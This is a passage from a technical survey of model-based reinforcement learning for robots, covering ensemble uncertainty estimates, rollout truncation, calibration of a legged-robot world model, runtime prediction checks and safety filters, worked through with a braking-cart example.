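The clearest advantage of a dynamics model is that its predictions can be checked. If the model predicts a speed of 0.80 m/s after the next step, the robot can compare that with a sensor reading a tenth of a second later. A plain policy outputs only an action, such as "brake", with no prediction to check. A critic predicts a sum of future rewards, but a shortfall in that sum shows up late and doesn't reveal whether the brake, the floor or a sensor has changed.

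This advantage depends on having a model at run time, whatever method produced the policy. An MBPO policy that runs without its model gives engineers nothing more to check than a model-free policy does. Engineers can also run a dynamics model alongside a model-free policy as a monitor. Whichever kind of policy the robot uses, someone has to write the code that compares the model's predictions with what happens, and decide what the robot should do when they don't match.

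Hardware evidence for a fair comparison is limited. Zou and colleagues tested their policy only against conventional controllers. Amigo and colleagues tested PPO, a model-free algorithm, but trained it inside the same learned world model. Neither experiment shows how a policy trained directly on the robot would handle the same change.

*EMPIRIC* (2026) describes an agent that represents unfamiliar mechanisms as code added to a physics simulator, plans in that simulator, and revises the code when its predictions don't match the robot's experience. The agent succeeded in every run of five simulated manipulation tasks, and a physical robot learned enough from two gusts to plan a cascade of two dominoes. The median run took 107 minutes, so the method suits robots that can pause between attempts but not robots that must react immediately.

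## Telling when a prediction can be trusted

A robot can measure a prediction's error only after it has acted. To judge the prediction beforehand, it needs a proxy for the error that it can compute from the model alone, usually the disagreement among the members of a probabilistic ensemble.

### Disagreement as a substitute for error

The members of an ensemble make similar predictions where every resampled copy of the recordings contains similar transitions. Elsewhere, each member extrapolates from its own copy, and the predictions spread out, as they did for the cart's stop from 1.0 m/s. More data would reduce this spread, so the spread can serve as an estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

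The estimate works only if the networks are flexible enough to fit the real dynamics. If the true braking rate is a curved function of speed but every member can only fit a straight line, more data will make their predictions converge on the same wrong line.

Frauenknecht and colleagues illustrate the idea with two maps of a small example, one of the model's error and one of its uncertainty. Both are low near the training data and high away from it. They therefore define a *certain region*,

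$$\mathcal{E} = \{(s, a) : u(s, a) < \kappa_1\}$$

where $u$ is the epistemic uncertainty and $\kappa_1$ is a threshold. The region consists of pairs of states and actions. For a cart that has often coasted at 1.0 m/s but never braked from there, coasting at that speed lies inside the region and braking lies outside it. The bound on the return gap depends on the worst model error wherever the robot uses the model, so staying inside the region should tighten the bound, as long as disagreement really follows error.

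### Shorten, penalise or stop

The simplest precaution is to keep every rollout short, as MBPO does. This requires no uncertainty estimate, but it cuts off accurate rollouts along with inaccurate ones. MACURA, a 2024 algorithm from the Aachen group, instead adapts the length of each rollout to the model's uncertainty, up to a fixed maximum.

Another option is to subtract the uncertainty from the reward. Yu and colleagues introduced this in 2020 as Model-Based Offline Policy Optimization (MOPO). In *offline* learning, the policy trains on a fixed set of recordings and the robot collects nothing new, so it never finds out that an optimistic prediction was wrong. MOPO replaces the predicted reward $r$ with

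$$\tilde r(s, a) = r(s, a) - \lambda\, u(s, a)$$

where the weight $\lambda$ sets how much reward the policy must gain to justify a unit of uncertainty. Suppose a legged robot can choose among three behaviours:

| Behaviour | Predicted reward | Uncertainty | Score with λ = 0.5 | Score with λ = 1.0 | Score with λ = 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running | 10 | 5.0 | 7.5 | 5.0 | 0.0 |
| Walking | 8 | 2.2 | 6.9 | 5.8 | 3.6 |
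| Standing still | 4 | 0.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

The best choice changes from running to walking to standing still as the weight rises. Nothing in the formula indicates which weight is right.

A large enough reward can outweigh a penalty for uncertainty, but not a rule that ends the rollout when it leaves the region where the model is certain. In a Dyna-style method, such a rule only keeps unreliable transitions out of the training data and doesn't train the policy to avoid leaving the region. Some safety filters also discourage leaving by treating it as a failure.

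Engineers can also use a stopping rule while they fit the model. In *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty*, Zymla, Thiele and Pitz (2026) trained a model of ANYmal D on its own rollouts and ended each rollout once disagreement passed a threshold. Compared with training on fixed 32-step rollouts, this took 72% fewer rollout steps and reduced the error at 160 steps from 0.43 to 0.39 in normalised units. Training on fixed 8-step rollouts took almost as few rollout steps as the stopping rule (1,090 against 924), but the error at 160 steps was 0.46. The stopping rule therefore improves on a short fixed schedule mainly in long predictions. All the data came from simulation.

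### Infoprop, step by step

Infoprop, the rollout method behind the Mini Wheelbot's racing policy, changes both how a rollout proceeds and when it ends. Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues designed it to remove the extra randomness that comes from the usual method of picking a random ensemble member at each step (*On Rollouts in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, 2025).

The calculation is easiest to follow for one quantity, such as the distance the cart travels in its first 0.1 s of braking. Each member $e$ predicts a mean $\mu_e$ and a scatter variance $\sigma_e^2$. Infoprop first fuses them:

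$$\frac{1}{\bar\sigma^2} = \frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E}\frac{1}{\sigma_e^2}, \qquad \bar\mu = \bar\sigma^2\,\frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E}\frac{\mu_e}{\sigma_e^2}$$

Members that predict less scatter count for more in the fused mean. The fused variance $\bar\sigma^2$ estimates the randomness of the real cart. The part due to ignorance is the spread of the members' means around the fused one:

$$\sigma_\Delta^2 = \frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E}(\mu_e - \bar\mu)^2$$

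Infoprop then draws a sample $\hat s$ from a randomly chosen member. The sample differs from the fused mean partly because the cart is random and partly because the model is ignorant. The *gain* $K$ is the share of the difference to keep:

$$K = \frac{\bar\sigma^2}{\bar\sigma^2 + \sigma_\Delta^2}, \qquad \tilde\mu = \bar\mu + K(\hat s - \bar\mu), \qquad \tilde\sigma^2 = (1 - K)\,\bar\sigma^2$$

The next state in the rollout is a random draw from a Gaussian with mean $\tilde\mu$ and variance $\tilde\sigma^2$. With a perfect model, the gain is 1, the remaining variance $\tilde\sigma^2$ is 0, and each sample corresponds to exactly one real outcome. As disagreement grows, it becomes less clear which real outcome the sample stands for. Infoprop measures this loss of information as an *entropy* in bits. For outcomes sorted into bins of width $w$, it is roughly

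$$H \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\!\big(2\pi e\,\tilde\sigma^2\big) - \log_2 w$$

The table gives a worked example of the cart's braking step with four members, a sample of 9.2 cm and bins 1 mm wide. Variances are in cm².

| | Familiar speed | Unfamiliar speed |
|---|---|---|
| Members' means | 8.9, 8.9, 9.1, 9.1 cm | 8.6, 8.6, 9.4, 9.4 cm |
| Fused mean | 9.0 cm | 9.0 cm |
| Fused variance | 0.04 | 0.04 |
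| Disagreement variance | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| Gain | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Corrected mean | 9.16 cm | 9.04 cm |
| Remaining variance | 0.008 | 0.032 |
| Information lost | 1.9 bits | 2.9 bits |

At the familiar speed, samples have a variance of 0.05, so the corrected mean has a variance of $0.8^2 \times 0.05 = 0.032$. Adding the remaining 0.008 gives 0.04, the fused variance. At the unfamiliar speed, the sum is $0.2^2 \times 0.20 + 0.032$, which is also 0.04. An Infoprop rollout therefore always has the same spread as the fused estimate for the real cart. If variances add up over 25 steps, the standard deviation is 1.0 cm at either speed. The usual method would give 1.1 cm at the familiar speed and 2.2 cm at the unfamiliar one.

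This correction has a drawback. Once Infoprop has removed the disagreement from the spread, an unreliable rollout looks much like a reliable one, so the method needs a separate rule for stopping. It ends a rollout when a single step loses more than $\kappa_1$ bits, or when the running total exceeds a second threshold:

$$\sum_{k} H_k > \kappa_2$$

With a total budget of 20 bits, the cart's rollout would last 10 steps at the familiar speed and 6 at the unfamiliar one.

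Frauenknecht and colleagues set both thresholds from the model's losses on recorded transitions. For each measured quantity, $\kappa_1$ is the loss that 99% of those transitions stay below. They set $\kappa_2$ to 100 times the loss at the first percentile, which allows about 100 steps if each is as good as the model's best predictions. Because the thresholds depend on the model's own losses, a poor model gets looser ones. An engineer who needs a limit in centimetres still has to find out how much physical error each threshold allows.

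In tests on a simulated hopper, Infoprop rollouts of up to 100 steps stayed close to the real distribution, while MBPO's 11-step rollouts spread widely. Infoprop learned at least as well as MACURA on several simulated tasks and clearly better than MBPO. But on a humanoid, learning was unstable despite the good predictions. Frauenknecht and colleagues suspect that the critic overfitted, which better rollouts don't fix.

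The method also assumes that, inside the certain region, the members don't understate the scatter and don't err together in the same direction.

### Offline learning for a four-legged robot

*Offline Robotic World Model* (Li, Krause and Hutter, 2025) applied MOPO's penalty to ANYmal D. Its model is a recurrent network that takes in the last 32 states and commands, or 0.64 s of motion. Five small output networks, called heads, share the recurrent part, and each predicts the next state. The penalty uses the spread of their predictions as its measure of uncertainty. PPO then trained the policy inside the model, with 4,096 simulated copies of the robot taking 100 steps, or 2 s, in each round.

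The weight $\lambda$ mattered as much as in the table of three behaviours. At 0.5 or less, the policy earned high rewards in the model, but outside the model the robot had unintended collisions or failed to walk. At 2.0 or more, the robot often stood still or made small, useless movements. At 1.0, it walked well. Li and colleagues also compared the method with others on a simulated arm, a humanoid and ANYmal D, using recordings that ranged from random motion to expert behaviour. The penalty helped most with walking, where methods without it led to falls and collisions.

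For the hardware experiment, ANYmal D walked for about an hour under an existing controller and recorded 180,000 transitions. Software drew random velocity commands, calculated where each would take the robot, and rejected those that led outside a rectangular boundary. A policy trained offline then ran on the robot. Li and colleagues document this with a video but report no fall rate or tracking error.

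The paper presents the result as learning without a physics simulator, but its appendix recommends adding simulated recordings with labels showing which feet touched the ground. The hour of recordings had no such labels and contained no falls or collisions, and the penalty was not enough to make learning fully stable on such data. The standard training set had 6 million transitions, equivalent to 33 hours of walking. ETH Zurich's project page for the later version, RWM-U, reports that adding "a modest amount of real robot data" made the policy perform better on hardware than policies trained in a simulator. This wording suggests that most of the other recordings did not come from the robot.

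Zymla and colleagues note that the released code lacks the offline training pipeline and the dataset, so other groups can't easily repeat the experiment. They rebuilt the method and found in simulation that the penalty closed the gap between returns inside and outside the model.

Offline training avoids the robot trials that online learning would need, but someone still has to choose the weight $\lambda$, which Li and colleagues say may need adjusting for each task. If the only way to test a weight is to run the policy on the robot, a weight that is too low may cause the falls that offline training was meant to prevent.

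### How accurate the uncertainty is

An uncertainty estimate can rank predictions correctly from best to worst and still be wrong about how large their errors are. Singh (2026), in *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, tested both properties on the five-headed ANYmal D model that the ETH group released. After 100 steps, the rank correlation between the heads' disagreement and the prediction error was 0.90, where 1 would be a perfect ordering. Part of this correlation arises because both quantities grow with time along any rollout. When Singh held the rollout and the number of steps fixed, the correlation was 0.42, which is still useful.

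The reported spread was much too small. If errors follow a Gaussian and the estimate is correct, 68% of outcomes fall within one standard deviation of the prediction. After 100 steps, only 4.6% did. To reach 68%, Singh had to multiply the spread by 6.6 for one step, 31 for 100 steps and 42 for 368 steps.

This kind of error could be dangerous for the cart. Suppose its model predicts a stop after 0.25 m with a standard deviation of 1 cm, and the wall is 0.30 m away. The remaining 5 cm looks like a five-standard-deviation margin. If the true spread is 6.6 times as large, the margin is only 0.76 standard deviations, and the cart hits the wall in about 22% of attempts.

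Singh found several causes. The disagreement between heads was already too small after one step. The heads share 89% of their parameters, which limits how much their predictions can differ. Five separately trained networks were about twice as well calibrated at 100 steps. The released code also gives every head the same averaged prediction as its next input. When each head instead continued from its own predictions, coverage at 100 steps rose from 4.6% to 33%.

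The model's estimate of aleatoric uncertainty had a different fault. Training compares a random sample $\mu + \sigma\epsilon$ from each head with the recorded value $y$. The expected squared error is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\mu + \sigma\epsilon - y)^2\big] = (\mu - y)^2 + \sigma^2$$

for random noise $\epsilon$ with mean 0 and variance 1. This is smallest when $\sigma = 0$, however noisy the robot is. The likelihood loss described earlier for probabilistic ensembles doesn't have this flaw. Li and colleagues took the low values to mean that the robot's motion was nearly free of randomness, but the model would have reported low values anyway.

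A larger penalty weight $\lambda$ can make up for a spread that is always too small by the same factor, but it can't fully correct a factor that rises from 6.6 to 31 within one rollout. The penalty can also be too strong. In one of Singh's own models, whose heads disagreed more, the policy learned to end its simulated episodes after one step instead of 228. If each step brings a reward of 1.0 and a penalty of 1.5, 228 steps score −114 and one step scores −0.5, so the policy scores higher by falling at once. Singh attributes part of this failure to mistakes in how that model was scaled and trained.

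Engineers can partly correct the uncertainty estimate after training. Singh fitted one multiplier to the estimate for each rollout length, using nine recorded episodes, and tested it on the tenth. Coverage at one standard deviation came within ten percentage points of 68% at all six lengths tested. At two standard deviations and 100 steps, coverage was 84% instead of 95%, because large errors, which matter most for safety, were more common than in a Gaussian distribution. Conformal prediction, a related method used in some safety filters, sets margins directly from held-out errors.

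These figures come from one released model, tested on simulator recordings of one gait on flat ground. The model may have been trained on the same recordings, so its errors on new data could be larger.

### Dreamer's return to the familiar

In a model of joint angles and speeds, a rollout that goes wrong usually ends in strange states where the ensemble's members disagree. Berger and colleagues tested whether disagreement also reveals bad rollouts in Dreamer's latent model. They used four simulated tasks: swinging up a pole on a cart, and moving a cheetah, a hopper and a walker. For each task, they trained both the Gaussian and the categorical version of the model with five random seeds, and trained an ensemble of five networks to predict the next latent state.

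The researchers started 50-step rollouts from the ten states where each ensemble's members disagreed least and the ten where they disagreed most. The policy chose its actions inside the model, which received no new images. An added decoder converted the latent states into body positions. The researchers then ran the same actions in the simulator from the same starting point and compared the positions step by step. They repeated each rollout ten times, which gave 500 samples per step in each setting.

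From the unfamiliar starts, disagreement was high at first but soon fell to the level seen from the familiar starts, while the position error stayed high. From the familiar starts, disagreement stayed low even as the error grew. By contrast, when they ran a probabilistic ensemble of measured states on a similar cheetah, its rollout from an unfamiliar start became visibly unstable and its uncertainty stayed high.

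Berger and colleagues attribute the difference to *attractors*, regions of the latent space that the training data covered well and that the model's transitions lead towards, even when the real robot would go elsewhere. Disagreement measures only how predictable the next step is from the current latent state. Once a rollout has drifted into a familiar region, the next step is easy to predict, but the rollout no longer describes the robot. For example, if a camera model of the cart was trained on stops from 0.5 m/s, a rollout that starts at 1.0 m/s might drift towards the images of a slower cart and predict, with no disagreement, that the cart stops well before the wall.

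Over 5,000 rollouts per setting, the model also predicted systematically higher rewards than the simulator gave for the same actions. A likely reason is that data from a trained policy mostly shows good performance, so the regions familiar to the model are also the rewarding ones. The model's reward predictions were accurate when it received a new image before each one-step prediction. The problem therefore affects training inside the model and long plans more than next-step predictions for a robot with a working camera.

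Disagreement fell partly because the researchers chose the unfamiliar starting states for their extreme disagreement, and such states usually lead to less extreme ones. The familiar starts are stronger evidence that disagreement can fail to track error. They were chosen for low disagreement, so selection alone would make it rise, but it stayed low while the error increased. Adding up uncertainty along the rollout, as Infoprop does, might preserve the early warning from an unfamiliar start, but it would do little for a familiar one because there is little disagreement to add up.

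Berger and colleagues call the attractor patterns observations, not definitive findings. Their evidence is two-dimensional plots of the best training run for each task, and they have no formal account of the mechanism. They suspect the patterns come from the way such latent models learn, in which case better uncertainty estimates alone would not remove them. The experiments cover only recurrent state space models in simulation, so they don't show how often the patterns occur on real robots or in other latent models. The results are still a good reason not to accept low disagreement in a Dreamer-type rollout as proof of accuracy.

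### Errors that all members share

Disagreement can't reveal a mistake that every member makes. Write each member's prediction as the true value $y$ plus a shared error $b$ and an individual error $\epsilon_e$:

$$\mu_e = y + b + \epsilon_e$$

The simple average of the predictions is $y + b + \bar\epsilon$, where $\bar\epsilon$ is the average individual error. Measured around that average, the disagreement is

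$$\frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E}(\mu_e - \bar\mu)^2 = \frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E}(\epsilon_e - \bar\epsilon)^2$$

The shared error $b$ has cancelled out. Suppose three members predict braking rates of 1.95, 2.00 and 2.05 m/s² on a wet floor where the real rate is 1.5 m/s². Their standard deviation is 0.04 m/s², but their shared error is 0.5 m/s², about 12 times as large. Using thirty members trained on the same dry-floor data would not help.

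Faulty recordings can cause shared errors, as can missing information such as the state of the floor. Singh found that the released evaluation code for ANYmal D fed each command to the model one step late, which raised the one-step error by 55%. If engineers made that mistake in the training data, every member would learn the same wrong delay.

Learned models can also fail to predict failures that are missing from their training data. The 10,000 recorded steps that Singh used contain no fall. Three single-network models built from those steps predicted a fall in at most 0.2% of rollouts, but the policies trained in them fell in every test in a separate physics simulator. A version with five heads and an uncertainty penalty did not solve the problem, as one policy trained in it stood still and the other fell every time.

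### Checking predictions while the robot runs

Comparing the predicted speed with the measured one exposed the wet floor, and the same check can reveal other shared errors. For a single quantity, a monitor can calculate

$$z_t = \frac{s_t - \bar\mu_t}{\sqrt{\bar\sigma_t^2 + \sigma_{\Delta,t}^2}}$$

where $s_t$ is the measurement and the other terms come from the prediction made one step earlier. A value far from zero means that the prediction missed by more than the model's stated uncertainty allows.

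The alarm threshold is a compromise between false alarms and missed problems. With Gaussian errors and 50 checks a second, an alarm set at three standard deviations would go off about every seven seconds on a robot with nothing wrong, and one set at five would go off about every ten hours. False alarms would be more frequent on legged robots, because they have many measured quantities and large errors can be more common than a Gaussian predicts. If the model understates its uncertainty as badly as the one Singh tested, the alarm would go off almost constantly. Engineers should therefore set the threshold from prediction errors recorded during normal operation rather than from the model's own uncertainty estimates.

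Averaging prediction errors makes small changes easier to detect but delays the alarm. Suppose a worn brake shifts every error by one standard deviation. A single reading would not stand out, but the average of 25 independent readings has a standard deviation one fifth as large, so the same shift would equal five standard deviations of the average. Collecting those readings takes half a second, in which a cart moving at 1.0 m/s travels 0.5 m, twice its normal stopping distance. A slower cart would travel less far before the monitor could detect the fault.

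The check needs real measurements. Singh also looked for signals that could show, within a rollout and without new data, when a prediction had become worse than assuming that nothing changes. A score for physical consistency did no better than chance, and a measure of how fast errors grow did worse than counting steps. Singh then reset the model to the true state a limited number of times per rollout. Resetting at regular intervals gave lower errors than waiting for a signal, even when the signal was calibrated disagreement. A robot that uses long predictions should therefore update them from its sensors on a fixed schedule, whether or not the model appears uncertain.

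Monitoring tests predictions only for actions the robot has taken. If a cart coasts across a wet floor, accurate predictions along the way don't show that it can predict how it will brake there. The robot can use disagreement to reject an untried action in advance, so the two checks cover different errors. The robot also needs a safe response when an alarm goes off. The cart can slow down, but the Mini Wheelbot would fall over if it switched off its motors.

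## Enforcing safety limits with a learned model

To keep a robot within a safety limit, engineers have to make it act before it reaches the limit, and they need a model to work out how early. For example, if a cart moving at 1.0 m/s needs 0.25 m to stop, an alarm that goes off when a wall is 0.20 m ahead is too late to prevent a crash.

### Failure sets, viable states and safety filters

The *failure set* contains the states that must never occur. Engineers usually describe it with a *margin function* $\ell(s)$, which is negative in those states. For the cart, $\ell$ is the distance $d$ to the wall, and a negative distance means a collision.

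A state is *viable* if some sequence of actions still avoids failure for good. With speed $v$ and braking rate $b$, the cart is viable when

$$d \ge \frac{v^2}{2b}$$

Papers use different terms for states where failure can no longer be avoided. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, call a state *irrecoverable* if it isn't a failure yet but every course of action leads to one. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) uses the term *backward reachable tube* for the set of all states from which failure is inevitable.

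A rule that only forbids failure in the next step is too weak. If the cart acts every 0.1 s, such a rule lets it coast until it is 0.10 m from the wall. It then brakes but still hits the wall at 0.77 m/s.

A *safety filter* sits between the policy and the motors and replaces actions that would make the robot's state non-viable. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, define a perfect filter $\phi$ by two conditions:

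$$\phi(s,a) \in \mathcal{A}_{\text{safe}}(s) \ \text{ for every } a, \qquad \phi(s,a) = a \ \text{ for every } a \in \mathcal{A}_{\text{safe}}(s)$$

The set $\mathcal{A}_{\text{safe}}(s)$ contains the actions that are certain to leave the robot in a viable state. The first condition keeps the robot safe, and the second prevents needless interference. With steps of 0.1 s, a perfect filter lets the cart coast at 0.36 m, because 0.26 m will remain after the step, but makes it brake at 0.34 m. The filter needs no information about the task, so the same one can filter actions from a planner, a model-free policy or a person with a joystick.

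### Penalties on predicted failures

Engineers can also leave the policy unfiltered and subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the model predicts a failure. Thomas and colleagues worked out how large the penalty must be in a system without randomness. Suppose that rewards lie between $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$, that failure follows within $H^*$ steps of entering an irrecoverable state, and that a failed robot receives $-C$ at every step from then on. An unsafe action can earn at most $H^*$ steps of the highest reward before the penalties start, while a safe action leads to at least the lowest reward forever. The safe action is therefore always worth more if

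$$\frac{r_{\max}(1-\gamma^{H^*}) - C\gamma^{H^*}}{1-\gamma} < \frac{r_{\min}}{1-\gamma}, \qquad \text{or} \qquad C > \frac{r_{\max} - r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H^*}} - r_{\max}$$

The cart earns a reward of 0 or 1 per step, and an irrecoverable cart hits the wall within five steps. With $\gamma = 0.95$, the penalty $C$ must exceed 0.29 per step, a discounted total of about 5.8, so the cart's original penalty of 100 for a crash is more than enough. If failure could take 50 steps, the total would have to exceed 240.

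This calculation assumes a correct model. For a learned model, Thomas and colleagues replace the single predicted next state with a set of possible ones, $\hat T(s,a)$, and give each action the value of its worst outcome:

$$Q(s,a) = \tilde r(s,a) + \gamma \min_{s' \in \hat T(s,a)} \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

where $\tilde r$ is the reward with the penalty included. They call the model *calibrated* if the set always contains the true next state. Given a calibrated model and a large enough $C$, the action with the highest value is safe in any state where some action has a value of at least $r_{\min}/(1-\gamma)$. In a state where no action reaches that value, the theorem promises nothing.

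The practical algorithm adds the penalty to MBPO and uses ten-step rollouts. On four simulated robots, including a hopper and a humanoid, it matched or beat the returns of several model-free safe-learning methods with a fraction of their failures. Plain MBPO learned about as quickly but failed more often. The practical algorithm averages over the ensemble because taking the worst outcome limited exploration, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

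### Constraints inside the planner

A planner can also keep safety separate from reward. In the *constrained cross-entropy method*, only action sequences with a predicted cost below a threshold can become elites. In the cart's earlier search, requiring every plan to stop at least 5 cm from the wall would reject 0.74 s of coasting but allow 0.70 s. If the brake then slowed the cart at 1.8 m/s² instead of 2.0, the cart would still stop 2 cm from the wall.

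The constraint applies only to the steps within the planner's horizon. With a horizon of 0.3 s, a cart 0.35 m from the wall could coast to 5 cm away, still at full speed, without violating the constraint. The horizon must either be long enough to include the stop or end in a state that the planner knows to be viable.

Many constrained methods limit only the *expected* cost. If a crash has a cost of 1 and the budget is 0.1, the limit allows the cart to crash in one run out of ten. Oh and colleagues reject this approach for catastrophic failures and require the probability of failure to be zero.

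Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov (2025), in *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning*, point out that the constrained cross-entropy method treats its cost estimates as exact. Their planner compares each plan with the predicted behaviour of a policy trained for safety. It keeps plans with at least as much predicted reward and no more predicted cost than the policy's average, and falls back on the policy if no plan qualifies. A second check compares the value of the planned action with that of the policy's action. These checks make the robot less likely to carry out a bad plan, but they rely on learned estimates for both options. They also compare plans only with the policy, so an unsafe plan can pass if the policy is unsafe too.

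### Predictive filters, barrier functions and reachability

A *predictive safety filter* simulates the proposed action and then a fallback, such as full braking, until the robot reaches a state known to be safe. When the cart is 0.36 m from the wall, its filter predicts 0.10 m of coasting and 0.25 m of braking. The cart would stop 1 cm from the wall, so the filter allows the action. The filter can be needlessly strict if the fallback is poor. For example, a robot that could swerve round an obstacle must brake early if its fallback can only brake.

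A *control barrier function* $h(s)$ is zero or positive inside a chosen safe set and negative outside it. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Certifiable Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Control-Affine Dynamics Approximation*, use a version for discrete time steps, which allows an action only if

$$h(s_{t+1}) \ge (1-\eta)\,h(s_t), \qquad 0 < \eta \le 1$$

The robot can therefore use up at most a fraction $\eta$ of its remaining margin in one step. If it starts inside the set and always has an action that meets the condition, it never leaves.

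For the cart, $h = d - v^2/(2b)$ works. At 0.45 m and 1.0 m/s, $h$ is 0.20 m, so with $\eta = 0.3$ it must be at least 0.14 m after the next step. Coasting would reduce $h$ to 0.10 m. If the cart's brake were adjustable, the filter would choose the permitted action closest to the proposed one, which is to brake at about 0.75 m/s². This filter slows the cart gently on the way to the limit, whereas a perfect filter in the sense above waits until the last moment to brake.

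An engineer has to find a suitable $h$, which is hard for most robots. *Hamilton-Jacobi reachability* instead computes the viable states from the dynamics $f$ and the margin function. It looks for a value function that satisfies

$$V(s) = \min\Big\{\ell(s),\ \max_a V\big(f(s,a)\big)\Big\}$$

$V(s)$ is the smallest margin the robot will ever have if it acts as safely as possible from now on. A negative value means failure is inevitable. For a cart at 0.20 m and 1.0 m/s, the current margin $\ell$ is 0.20 m, but $V$ is −0.05 m.

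The exact calculation divides the state space into a grid. With 100 points per dimension, the cart's two dimensions require 10,000 points, and the six dimensions of a three-joint arm require a trillion. Shih, Meier and Rai, in *A Framework for Online Updates to Safe Sets for Uncertain Dynamics*, put the practical limit at five dimensions and cite a four-dimensional calculation that took three days. For larger systems, researchers train neural networks to approximate $V$, which adds errors.

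Shih and colleagues also addressed inaccurate dynamics models. They trained a fallback policy for a range of masses and similar parameters. The robot estimates those parameters from its own motion and simulates the fallback under the current estimates to decide whether its state is safe. The robot starts with a cautious estimate of the viable states and expands that estimate as it learns. In simulation, this let a quadrotor and a three-joint arm avoid obstacles reliably. The cart could estimate its braking rate this way, but only after braking.

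### A margin for the cart

Suppose the cart has made several stops from full speed, and the members of its ensemble now estimate braking rates between 1.6 and 2.1 m/s². A cautious filter uses the lowest estimate and intervenes at

$$\frac{1.0^2}{2 \times 1.6} = 0.3125 \text{ m}$$

(This assumes continuous checking. A filter that checks every 0.1 s must act up to 0.1 m earlier.) On the dry floor, where the true rate is 2.0 m/s², the cart stops 6 cm short of the wall. On a wet floor that allows only 1.5 m/s², it reaches the wall at

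$$\sqrt{1.0^2 - 2 \times 1.5 \times 0.3125} = 0.25 \text{ m/s}$$

The margin halves the impact speed, which was 0.5 m/s without it, but doesn't prevent the collision. The filter worked as designed, but it guaranteed that the cart would never hit the wall only if the brake could slow it by at least 1.6 m/s², which it couldn't do on this floor. Every method for enforcing a limit depends on a similar condition.

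| Method | What it guarantees | What must be true |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty | The best policy in the model chooses safe actions | The predicted set contains the true next state, and failure follows within $H^*$ steps |
| Constraint in the planner | The chosen plan meets the limit in the model | The predicted costs are right, and the plan ends in a viable state |
| Predictive filter | The fallback can still bring the robot to a safe state | The real fallback goes as simulated |
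| Barrier function | The robot stays in the chosen set | The predicted $h$ is right, and a permitted action always exists |
| Reachability | The robot stays viable | The dynamics and the computed value function are right |

Engineers can relax these conditions by adding a margin for error, but this reduces performance, as does widening the randomisation in a simulator. No finite margin covers every floor, so someone has to decide where the cart may drive. Oh and colleagues refer to the *operational design domain*, the stated conditions under which a system should never fail in a particular way.

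### Setting the margin from measured errors

*Conformal prediction* derives a margin from a model's errors on held-out data. Suppose engineers record 19 stops and note how far each predicted stopping distance was from the measured one. For a 90% guarantee, they take the 18th smallest error, because $\lceil (19+1) \times 0.9 \rceil = 18$. If that error is 3 cm, the next stopping distance will be within 3 cm of its prediction with a probability of at least 90%.

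The method works for any model and any error distribution, but the new stop must be *exchangeable* with the old ones, which means that shuffling it in among them would make no statistical difference. A guarantee based on nineteen stops on a dry floor therefore doesn't apply on a wet floor. Recordings from a robot that is still learning usually break the condition too, because its behaviour keeps changing.

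*Adaptive conformal inference* adjusts the margin while the robot runs. If $\alpha$ is the target share of misses, the method sets the margin from a working value $\alpha_t$ and updates it after each step:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \lambda(\alpha - \text{err}_t)$$

where $\text{err}_t$ is 1 if the error exceeded the margin and 0 otherwise, and $\lambda$ sets the speed of adjustment. A miss lowers $\alpha_t$, which widens the next margin. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, cite a bound that holds for any sequence of data, wet floors included:

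$$\left|\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\text{err}_t - \alpha\right| \le \frac{\max\{\alpha,\,1-\alpha\} + \lambda}{T\lambda}$$

With $\alpha = 0.02$ and $\lambda = 0.05$, the bound allows up to 23% of the first 100 predictions to miss, and up to 2.2% of the first 10,000. It also allows misses to cluster. If a cart drives for 245 steps and brakes for five, the predictions could miss on every braking step and still meet a 2% target.

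Zhou and colleagues combined this method with a barrier function. Their dynamics model is *control-affine*, which means that the action enters only through multiplication by a term that depends on the state:

$$s_{t+1} = f(s_t) + g(s_t)\,a_t$$

This form simplifies the search for the nearest permitted action. On a simulated cart that balances a pole, the search took 0.38 ms, compared with 2.51 ms for a model without the structure. A planner proposes an action, and the filter requires the predicted next state $\hat s_{t+1}$ to satisfy

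$$h(\hat s_{t+1}) - (1-\eta)\,h(s_t) \ge S$$

where $S$ is the margin from past errors in the left-hand side.

The tests started from deliberately wrong models. In one, the cart was 50% too heavy. In the other, a quadrotor was 20% too light and there was no wind. The robots then learned corrections from data. Zhou and colleagues ran 100 experiments on each system and counted a run as safe only if $h$ stayed positive throughout every training episode.

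| System | Model-based learner without a filter | Barrier function without a margin | Barrier function with the conformal margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart and pole | 0% safe | 19% safe | 100% safe |
| Quadrotor | 0% safe | 0% safe | 98% safe |

The margin clearly made the robots safer in these simulations. The stated guarantee is that the true barrier condition holds at each step with probability at least $1-\alpha$, or 98% here. The proof takes this probability from adaptive conformal prediction, but the bound that Cao and Bansal cite applies to the average over time, not to each step. The experiments can't show whether the guarantee holds at each step either, because their results are counts of whole runs, and two unsafe runs in 100 are compatible with a true rate of about 6%. Zhou and colleagues have not yet tested the method on a physical robot.

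### Filters inside a world model

Some failures have no convenient formula. Nobody can easily write a margin function for spilling sweets from a soft bag, but a person can recognise a spill in a picture. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, built a filter from such judgements in four steps:

1. Train a world model on recordings that include failures.
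2. Label the images that show a failure, and train a classifier $\ell(z)$ to recognise failures from the latent state $z$.
3. Use reinforcement learning inside the world model to learn a value function and a fallback policy.
4. At run time, predict the latent state that the proposed action leads to, and switch to the fallback if its value is below a threshold.

The third step uses a discounted version of the reachability equation, which makes the learning converge:

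$$V(z) = (1-\gamma)\,\ell(z) + \gamma\min\Big\{\ell(z),\ \max_a \mathbb{E}\big[V(\hat z')\big]\Big\}$$

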